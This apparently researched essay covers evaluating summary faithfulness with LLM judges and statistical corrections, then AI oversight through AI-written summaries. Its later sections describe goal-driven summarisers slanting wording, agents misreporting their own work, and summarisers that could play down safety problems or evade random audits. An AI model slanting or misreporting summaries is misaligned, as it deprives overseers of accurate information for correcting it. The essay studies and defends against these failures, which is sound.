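A model asked whether a summary is accurate often misses errors it can find when told the summary is wrong. Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, use this tendency in a method called MADISSE. Two copies of a model start from the verdict that a summary is faithful and two from the verdict that it is unfaithful, whatever the model would have concluded by itself. They argue for up to three rounds and may change their verdicts. If they still disagree, other copies read the arguments and vote.

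The table shows results for Llama 3 70B on summaries of meetings.

| Method | Unfaithful summaries caught | Faithful summaries accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One model, asked directly | 43% | 93% |
| Debate without assigned verdicts | 42% | 96% |
| Debate with assigned verdicts | 74% | 75% |
| Three such debates, all agents' votes pooled | 70% | 88% |

Debate helped only when the agents were assigned starting verdicts. Part of the change came from greater strictness. In a test on a different dataset, with five agents per debate, the method caught 63% of unfaithful summaries when three agents started from "unfaithful", and 28% when three started from "faithful". It accepted 77% of faithful summaries in the first setup and 96% in the second. The split of starting verdicts therefore works partly like a threshold that the tester can set.

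MADISSE would be useless for summary B because its guidelines instruct the agents to accept a summary that omits crucial details or covers only a minor point. To test whether a summary keeps the central claim, the tester would have to replace those guidelines with a rubric like the one above and assign "kept" and "lost" as the opening verdicts. Nobody seems to have tested this version.

Koupaee and colleagues also introduced a category for summaries that readers can fairly interpret in two ways, only one of them faithful. In one example, Angela Merkel speaks "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". The article supports this if Brexit is a separate event, but not if Trump commented on it. Linguists and experts found such ambiguities in 131 of 770 summary sentences about meetings, or 17%. The loose phrase "the harm is local" in summary A of the rental passage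 is ambiguous in the same way.

Llama 3 70B was not very good at finding these cases. Its best balanced accuracy was 71%, which it reached when it could read the arguments from a debate. A person should therefore check the summaries that the judge calls ambiguous. The tester can then report two error rates, one counting the ambiguous summaries as keeping the claim and one counting them as losing it.

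### Scoring by shared information

*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) proposes asking the judge whether two summaries come from the same source, rather than asking about their quality. Some pairs do come from the same source, and others are shuffled so that they don't. The score is the share of same-source pairs the judge recognises, plus the share of shuffled pairs it rejects, minus 1. It is 0 if the judge can't tell the two kinds of pair apart and 1 if it always can.

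The method is based on a theorem called the data processing inequality. Someone who rewrites a summary without returning to the source can lose information about the source but can't add any. Distorting a summary should therefore not increase the information it shares with an honest summary of the same text.

In one test, GPT-4o mini wrote summaries under about 30 instructions, some asking for accuracy and others for minimal effort or deliberate distortion. The measure was how often a method ranked a pair of faithful summaries above a pair with one faithful and one bad summary, where guessing gives 0.5. On seven summarisation datasets, the shared-information score reached 0.73 to 0.77. The same model, given the source and asked which summary was better, reached 0.65 to 0.73.

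They then tampered with the surface text of Reddit post summaries, for example by switching letter case or inserting strings of characters. The shared-information score still reached 0.71 to 0.76, while the quality judge reached only 0.54 to 0.67. The theorem's protection was incomplete in practice, because all four kinds of tampering slightly raised the raw shared-information scores.

The quality judge had a vague prompt that mentioned helpfulness, depth and creativity. On news articles, it gave an average score of 0.70 to summaries containing an invented conspiracy theory and 0.23 to the human-written references, even though it had access to the source. This is good evidence against asking a judge to rate general quality, but it doesn't show that a judge with a narrow rubric would fail in the same way.

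Shared information also doesn't measure whether a summary keeps the central claim. A summariser that reversed every recommendation would preserve all the information in them, because anyone who knew the rule could reverse them back. Summary B mentions rents, noise, the old town and bans in other cities, so a judge would easily match it to other summaries of the rental passage. Robertson and Koyejo say that the score measures information shared with other summaries, not correctness. The score could help a tester find lazy or fabricated summaries, but not ones that lose the claim.

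### Inconsistent and partial judges

The same judge can give different verdicts on the same text. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that judges were about 86% consistent with themselves at a temperature of 1, and that different judges agreed 76% of the time. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, ran one judge ten times on 200 items per task. The average scores were stable enough to separate good models from bad ones, but their uncertainty was about as large as the gap between neighbouring models in the ranking.

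Averaging repeated runs reduces random variation but doesn't remove consistent preferences, such as favoring answers in a particular position. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open-weight models as judges, showing them pairs of answers in both orders. Swapping the order changed the verdict in 55% of cases. Showing the judge one summary at a time avoids this problem.

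Judges also favoured answers from their own model family, supporting them by 3 to 8 percentage points more than other judges did, although no judge scored its own text. Familiarity may be part of the reason, because text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, word for word. Adjusting for predictability reduced the preference by 61%, which the researchers treat as descriptive, not as proof of a cause. These were older models answering general questions.

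Newer models show a similar preference when they judge summaries. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 rate human summaries and one another's on five-point scales. The other four judges rated human summaries 0.49 points above Claude's for faithfulness. Adding Claude's own ratings cut the gap to 0.26. To move the average that far, Claude must have scored its own summaries, relative to the human ones, more than a point higher than the other judges did.

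Even so, these judges preferred the human summaries overall, as human raters did. But in *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that nine small models rarely chose the human summary. Nearly all of them favored machine text more strongly when its wording differed more from the human version. The small models had to name the best summary, while the larger ones scored four separate qualities, so either model size or the question could explain the difference.

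The judge should come from a different model family than the summarisers, because a judge can favour its own summaries even when the summariser's name is hidden. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every medical judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did, and hiding the names removed only about 8% of the bias. Better rubrics don't control self-preference either, according to the paper. If the test covers every available family, the tester can use several judges and drop each one's verdicts on its own family.

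### From flags to an error rate

Suppose a judge flags 36 of 200 summaries, or 18%, as having lost the central claim. Some of these flags are false alarms, and the judge misses some summaries that did lose the claim. The correction uses the judge's sensitivity (Se), the share of claim-losing summaries it flags, and its specificity (Sp), the share of claim-keeping summaries it passes.

If a share θ of all summaries lose the claim, the flagged share *q* is

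*q* = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ).

The first term counts correct flags and the second counts false alarms. Solving for θ gives

θ = (*q* + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, and epidemiologists use it to correct for imperfect medical tests. With Se at 0.70 and Sp at 0.90, close to what pooled debates achieved on meeting summaries, the estimate is 0.08/0.60, or 13.3%. That is about 27 summaries. The judge flagged about 19 of them, and its other 17 or so flags were false alarms.

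If Sp is 0.82 instead, the estimate is zero, because the judge would flag 18% of perfect summaries. With an even lower Sp, the formula gives a negative rate. This happened in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), where the specificity for one dataset was estimated from three labelled items and three of its four corrected rates were negative. A negative result usually means the tester needs more labels.

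The tester should measure the judge's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) separately for each summariser. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied judges of two models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, Se + Sp − 1 was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. Using one model's figures to correct both models' scores made the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence. Even careful studies sometimes have to reuse figures measured on different material. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a judge's sensitivity (61 of 70) and specificity (91 of 94) on pairs of peer reviews that included AI reviews, then assumed the same figures held for pairs of human reviews.

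### How many labels the correction needs

Authors or experts have to label some summaries to measure Se and Sp. Estimating an Sp of 0.90 to within 5 percentage points takes about 140 summaries that kept the claim, and estimating an Se of 0.70 to within 10 points takes about 80 that lost it. If only 13.3% of summaries lose the claim, experts would have to label about 600 random ones to find those 80.

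The error rate itself depends on both sets of labels and on how many summaries the judge has read. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate. With *m*₁ labelled summaries that lost the claim, *m*₀ that kept it and *n* judged ones, it is

[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*₀ + θ² Se(1 − Se)/*m*₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

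(They count a correct answer as the positive case, so what they call sensitivity is called specificity here.) With 200 random labels, the 13.3% has a margin of about 12 points either way. Even if Se and Sp were known exactly, the margin would still be 9 points, because the judge has read only 200 summaries. In an example they give, about 200 labels make the whole interval narrower than 10 points, but the corrected rate there is zero, so the interval has no lower half.

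An expert's labels on a random sample also give a direct estimate of the error rate, without a judge. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers, Lee and colleagues found that human labels alone gave a more precise estimate than using any of the seven judges they tried. On an easier benchmark, using a judge gave the more precise estimate.

A third option is to combine them, as PPI++ does. This method, which Fiedler also tested, starts with the error rate that experts found in the labelled summaries. It then adds a fraction of the difference between the judge's flag rate on the unlabelled summaries and its flag rate on the labelled ones. Suppose experts find lost claims in 12% of the labelled summaries, and the judge flags 16% of those and 18% of the unlabelled ones. With a fraction of 0.47, the best value for this judge, the estimate is 12.9%.

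| Random summaries labelled | Experts alone | Judge, corrected by the formula | Experts and judge combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±9 | ±15 | ±8 |
| 200 | ±5 | ±8 | ±4 |
| 500 | ±3 | ±6 | ±3 |

*Approximate 95% margins in percentage points, calculated for a true rate of 13.3%, Se of 0.70, Sp of 0.90 and 2,000 other summaries that only the judge has read.*

With a judge of this quality, the formula is the worst way to use fresh labels, and the combined method is only slightly better than the experts alone. At this error rate, the formula would be the best option only if the judge's Se and Sp were about 0.91 or more. The formula is still useful when the labels come from an earlier batch with a different error rate, because PPI++ would be biased there, while the formula works if the judge makes the same kinds of mistake in both batches.

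### Combining the methods on a small budget

A tester with little money and few experts could work in this order.

1. Two readers write the reference claims for a few dozen texts before anyone sees a summary. Every later step depends on these claims, so they deserve the first of the budget.
2. An entailment model checks every summary in both directions. This costs little and finds many omissions, reversals and changes of scope.
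3. A judge from another model family applies the rubric to every summary. It can also catch shifts of emphasis.
4. Authors, or experts if the authors are unavailable, label a random sample that includes summaries nobody flagged. They shouldn't see the judge's verdicts. With about 50 labels, the tester should report the experts' rate and its margin. With 200 or more, combining them with the judge's flags is worth the small extra effort.
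5. Experts spend any remaining time on flagged summaries and on those where the judge and the entailment model disagree. This shows which errors a summariser makes, but these labels must stay out of the error rate because the sample isn't random.

The more elaborate methods can wait until these results show they are needed. Assigned verdicts are worth trying if the judge misses many of the lost claims that experts find, but a single debate can take a dozen or more model calls. ARC helps when the tester also needs to know which reasons a summary lost. The argument graph is mainly for debates with many speakers.

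## Supervising AI through summaries that AI has written

The tests described so far require someone to read the source and write down its central claim. People who supervise AI often don't have time to do this. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least three-quarters of their new code. They quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher wrote that staff have little choice but to have one copy of a model read another copy's output.

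Supervisors rely on AI-written summaries in several ways. An agent reports on its own work, a second model condenses the logs of many agents, and people training a model use short summaries to judge longer ones. The supervisor then approves, corrects or rewards the work based on the summary, so a summary that loses the central claim can lead directly to a wrong decision.

### Summaries of summaries

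In 2021, Wu and colleagues used summaries to help people judge other summaries. They wanted to train GPT-3 to summarise novels, but it could read only about 1,500 words at once. Judgments from people who had read the whole book would also have cost over 50 times as much. A program therefore cut each book into about 200 pieces. The model summarised every piece, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary was left. Most books took four rounds. People wrote example summaries or chose the better of two, and the researchers trained the model on these examples and choices.

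The test used the 40 most popular books of 2020, which the models had never seen. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated each other's and the models' from 1 to 7. The best model scored 6 on just over 5% of its summaries and 5 on more than 15%, but on average it did much worse than people. Many of the summaries read like lists of events. One version of the model had learned only from examples, and its best-rated summary of Barack Obama's memoir never mentions the 2008 election but spends two of its eight sentences on a woman called Laura who has breast cancer.

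During training, people judged each summary only against the text the model had just read. Above the first layer, that text was itself a set of summaries. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for a character's hand for a dance. The model saw only that passage and took it as a request for "her hand in marriage". A person judging the next layer would see a marriage proposal in the summaries the model had read, and so would accept it in the new summary. Wu and colleagues would have liked their judges to consult the book, but this would have complicated the task, and their models couldn't take in enough text.

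The rental passage could lose its claim in the same way if a program cut it in half and summarized each half separately. Summary B accurately summarizes sentences 1 to 3. If the summary of the other half mentioned only the two districts and the lost income, neither summary would include the recommendation. Anyone who compared the final summary with the two summaries it was made from would have no reason to object.

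If each layer keeps the central claim 95% of the time and errors at different layers are independent, four layers keep it 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of the time, so nearly one final summary in five has lost it.

Errors at different layers are probably not independent, so the true figure could be lower or higher. If one layer puts the claim in a subordinate clause, the next layer is more likely to drop it. If the share of claims each layer keeps falls from 95% to 93%, 90% and then 85% on the way up, only 68% of claims survive. Wu and colleagues saw some sign of this dependence, because extra training on the bottom layer also improved ratings one layer up.

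But some texts are harder than others at every layer. If all four layers fail on the same difficult 5% of texts, 95% of claims survive. Repetition helps too, since a thesis that appears in both the introduction and the conclusion has two chances to reach the final summary. But some themes emerge only from small details in many chapters. Wu and colleagues point out that each detail may be too minor for its chapter's summary, so the theme can be lost in the first round without an obvious mistake.

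Current models can read a whole book at once, so they need fewer layers of summaries to condense it. But layers also arise when an agent reports to a second agent that reports to a person, or when a monitoring system summarises thousands of exchanges and then summarises the summaries.

### Critiques that help people find flaws

A model can also help a supervisor by criticising a summary. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model at OpenAI to criticise summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. In one example, the summary describes a medieval kingdom, and the model's critique is that the setting is a video game.

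In the experiment, people listed as many flaws as they could in summaries of passages of roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words. Those who saw up to eight critiques by the model found about 50% more flaws than those who worked alone. When the model had also written the summary, the critiques raised the share of summaries in which people found any flaw from 54% to 78%, and lowered the average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

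Some of the summaries were deliberately misleading. Each writer had planted a flaw, tried to make it hard to spot, and later checked whether other people had found it. People working alone found the flaw 27% of the time, and people given critiques found it 45% of the time. The critiques didn't make people much more likely to accept bad criticisms, since the writers judged 71% of the criticisms made with help to be valid, compared with 73% of those made without it.

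Most of the model's critiques pointed out missing content, which a consistency check doesn't detect. But people who had the critiques still missed more than half of the planted flaws. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that their models could recognise a poor summary but not explain what was wrong with it, and larger models showed the same gap. A supervisor therefore shouldn't assume that a summary is good because the model didn't criticise it.

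These models are now very old, and the passages were short enough for people to check in about ten minutes. OpenAI's later paper on code, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), reports that people preferred a model's critiques of real errors to human critiques in 63% of cases, and that the models caught more bugs than paid reviewers did.

### People checking an agent's account of its work

Most agents provide a log of their steps, a summary and a final answer, but no critique. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors in such accounts, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

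In the first study, people gave tasks to Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. Most often the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. This happened six times, and only three people noticed.

The second study compared three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written explanation with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the explanation and 65% with the checklist. Each display came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain part of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show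 that an agent visited sensible websites in a logical order, but it can't show whether the agent read the right number on those sites.

In the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full log and compared this display with the ordinary log. People's verdicts were correct 77% of the time with the new display and 73% with the old one, a difference that could easily be chance. With the new display, people were faster when they correctly rejected an answer (230 seconds instead of 271), but they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong one (an average of 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6).

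Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the checklist's green ticks contributed to this. The ticks were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly reported meeting it. A supervisor who checks a summary against the agent's log has the same problem, because the agent wrote both.

People may also start out expecting the machine to be right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question an early OpenAI chat model, which they knew was usually but not always right. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. People scored 55% alone and 71% after talking to the model, slightly below the 75% they would have scored by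 accepting all its original answers.

Each of the 192 people had one question that the model originally got wrong, and 72 of them still answered it correctly. In 20 of those cases, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 of them, or about a fifth of the model's original errors, people caught the model in a contradiction or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways.

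Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, but not clearly better overall, and their stated probabilities were somewhat less accurate. In a second experiment, people researched a model's longer answers online. They became more confident in the answers, including wrong ones, whether or not GPT-4 had advised them on what to look up.

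A supervisor who expects a summary to be right may similarly look for passages that confirm it. As a safeguard, the supervisor could ask a model, before reading the summary, for the best evidence that the author supports a ban and the best evidence against, with quotations for both. Recchia and colleagues' results give some reason to try this, but their questions were not about summaries.

### A summariser with a goal of its own

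The errors described so far could all be accidents. But a summariser may have a reason to favour one conclusion, for example because its operator wants to sell something or because it is reporting on its own work. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) measured what happens when a model has such a goal and a fixed set of facts.

They wrote 160 scenarios in which someone faces a decision, such as whether to choose a health insurance plan, with three facts in favour and three against. Models, which were never told to mislead, summarised the facts twice, once with a neutral instruction and once in a role with an objective, such as an enrolment specialist whose programme aims to sign up more families.

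Omission was rare across the 12 model configurations tested. Summaries with a goal still included 98.5% of the unfavourable facts, compared with 99.6% for neutral ones. The order and wording changed more. With a goal, favourable facts came before unfavourable ones about 11 percentage points more often. The wording became more favourable in all 12 configurations, by an average of 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, as if one statement in five had gone from neutral to favourable.

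In the insurance example, the neutral summary listed the family's maximum annual cost as $8,900 and included a warning that the plan covered nothing outside its network except emergencies. The other summary contained the same facts but described the cost as "just $8,900" and the emergency exception as a "safety net". It also included a claim that the network restriction kept premiums low, which none of the facts supported.

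A consistency check might catch the statement about premiums, but the summary would still be slanted without that statement. Putting "just" before a correct figure doesn't make the figure false. Sentence order doesn't affect SummaC's score, because the score is an average over sentences. Coverage scores would be high, since nearly all the facts are there. The shared-information method would probably match the slanted summary with an honest one.

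Suppose a model with the goal of building support for a ban summarises the rental passage like this: "Rentals are pushing up rents in the old town, residents complain of noise, and several cities have already responded with bans. The columnist would merely cap licences in the two districts and not ban rentals." This summary contains the central claim and could pass the entailment test in both directions, but it makes the claim sound weak.

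Two people compared 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which summary in each pair was written with a goal. In the 25 pairs with the highest distortion scores, they picked the summary written with a goal as giving too favourable an impression in 56% of their judgments. In the 25 pairs with the lowest scores, they did so in 14%. The scores therefore reflect something that readers notice, at least when they have the facts and both summaries, though a supervisor normally has only one summary and no list of facts.

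A short summary has room for all six facts, so little had to be left out. A summary of a 100-page report has to omit nearly everything, and a model's goal could influence what it omits. *JANUS* may therefore understate the problem for long texts. The goals it tested also came from the prompt, and a preference learned in training might affect summaries differently.

Giannouris and colleagues found that adding an instruction not to soften or amplify any fact cut the shift in wording by nearly two-thirds in the two small models they tried it on. An operator who wants honest summaries can add this instruction. A supervisor who doesn't control the prompt can instead ask a model with no stake in the matter for a second summary, then compare the order and wording of the two.

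### Reading a random sample of the originals

Comparing summaries with each other can't show that any of them is right, so a supervisor still has to read some originals. If 5% of summaries misstate the central claim, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones are all correct is 0.95ⁿ. For 59 summaries this is just under 5%, so checking 59 against their originals gives a 95% chance of finding at least one misstatement. A supervisor who checks 59 and finds none can be fairly confident that the error rate is below about 5%.

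This assumes that the reader recognises every misstatement. In the study by Saunders and colleagues, participants found about a quarter of the planted flaws without help and just under half when given critiques. They were told to read only as much of the passage as they needed, so someone who reads the whole original should do better. The table shows how many originals the supervisor must read for a 95% chance of catching at least one misstatement.

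| Summaries that misstate the claim | Reader catches all | Reader catches half | Reader catches a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 119 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 239 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 1,197 |

Each text in the short-story study took researchers 60 to 90 minutes. At that rate, one person would need about two working weeks for 59 originals. That is practical for a system that writes thousands of summaries, but not for a single project with 60 reports.

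A random sample can also miss errors that are concentrated in a few important texts. Suppose 10 reports out of 10,000 describe a safety problem and the summariser plays down all ten. A sample of 59 has only about a 6% chance of including any of them. The supervisor should therefore read every original in the small group where a mistake would do the most harm, and sample the rest. The supervisor has to choose this group using something other than the summaries, such as which systems the work touched. Drawing the sample after the summaries are finished is also safer, because the summariser then can't take more care with the sampled texts. If there are several layers of summaries, the reader should compare the top summary with the original text, not with the layer below.

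### Testing what people understood

Another approach is to test the people who rely on the summaries. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits for companies that automate AI research. An independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and studies it. The people responsible then explain it without AI help, much as a student defends a thesis. If they can't, they pause that work and any release that depends on it until they can. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's permission to release.

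The group as a whole must show a thorough understanding of the design, how the implementation behaves and how the work was done. It must also show good familiarity with the key findings and the analysis of results. Nobody has to explain why a model behaves a certain way beyond what the field already knows.

An audit like this could catch a misleading summary that nobody had questioned. If a team had read only a summary like D, the auditor could ask where the result applies, and the team would give too broad an answer. But the auditor has to know the work well enough to notice the mistake. A team could also prepare by studying more AI summaries, since the ban on AI help covers only the meeting. The stricter standard should arguably apply to findings too, because that is where a summary's errors do the most harm.

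As a second benefit, Bodkin and colleagues expect people who might face an audit to read more carefully. They cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. They also found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code has grown while human review comments per line have fallen. This finding supports their view that attention is scarce, but doesn't show that audits would restore it.

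In public consultations, the people whose views are summarised can check the summary themselves. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts statements of common ground. Members of a group write their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts many candidate statements, a second predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Members then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

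In earlier experiments, participants endorsed these statements more than statements written by human mediators. The first drafts weighted majority and minority views in proportion to how many participants held them, but the revised drafts gave minority views too much weight. Tessler and colleagues ask how participants can trust that such a system derives its statements fairly and faithfully from what they wrote.

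People can endorse a statement that leaves out what they were arguing for, so endorsement doesn't fully show that the statement kept their central claim. For example, the columnist and a supporter of a ban might both accept "The council should act on short-term rentals in the old town". Members of a small group can read each other's opinions and see what is missing, but in a consultation with 100,000 people, each person can check only whether the statement includes their own view. Organisers would also need to compare the final statement with a random sample of opinions.

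### The case for relying on summaries

Supervisors still have good reason to use summaries, because for most of the material the realistic alternative is that nobody reads it at all. A person with a hundred hours could read perhaps 80 long reports or several thousand short summaries. If there is one alarming result among thousands of routine ones, that person is more likely to find it by reading the summaries, even if some are wrong.

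The best evidence on arguments is also fairly encouraging, since models summarising court opinions kept conclusions better than reasons or issues. People make mistakes in summaries too, and in Saunders and colleagues' study, model-written critiques helped people find flaws in honest human summaries as well as in the models' own. An employee summarising a colleague's work may also have a goal, such as pleasing a manager.

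The case for relying on summaries is strongest when mistakes are independent and somebody can correct them later. It is weaker when one model writes all the summaries, because its habits skew every report in the same direction, whereas ten human summarisers will usually have different bad habits. The case is weakest for decisions that nobody can reverse, where the effort of reading the original is small compared with the harm of being wrong.

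### What to ask of a summary

A supervisor who has only the summary can still ask its writer, or a second model with access to the source, for more than factual consistency:

- **Which passage states the central claim?** With a quotation and its location, a person can read that page even without time for the rest. If the author only implies the claim, the answer should say so and list the passages that support it.
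- **Where does the claim stop applying?** For the rental passage, the answer is outside the two districts.
- **What does the source concede to the other side?** A reader who knows that the columnist accepts the complaints about rents and noise won't mistake those complaints for the conclusion.
- **What did the agent look for and not find, and what did it assume?** Participants in the agent-checking studies valued this information. An estimated ticket price belongs here.
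- **Who wrote the summary, and with what instructions?** An agent reporting on its own work has an interest in the verdict, and so does a model with a sales target.
- **How many summaries lie between this one and the original?** If there are several, the quotation has to come from the original.

Answers from the same model can repeat its mistakes, so the supervisor should look up at least the first answer, which takes a minute or two per summary. If the quoted passage doesn't state or support the claim, the supervisor should read the original before acting on the summary.
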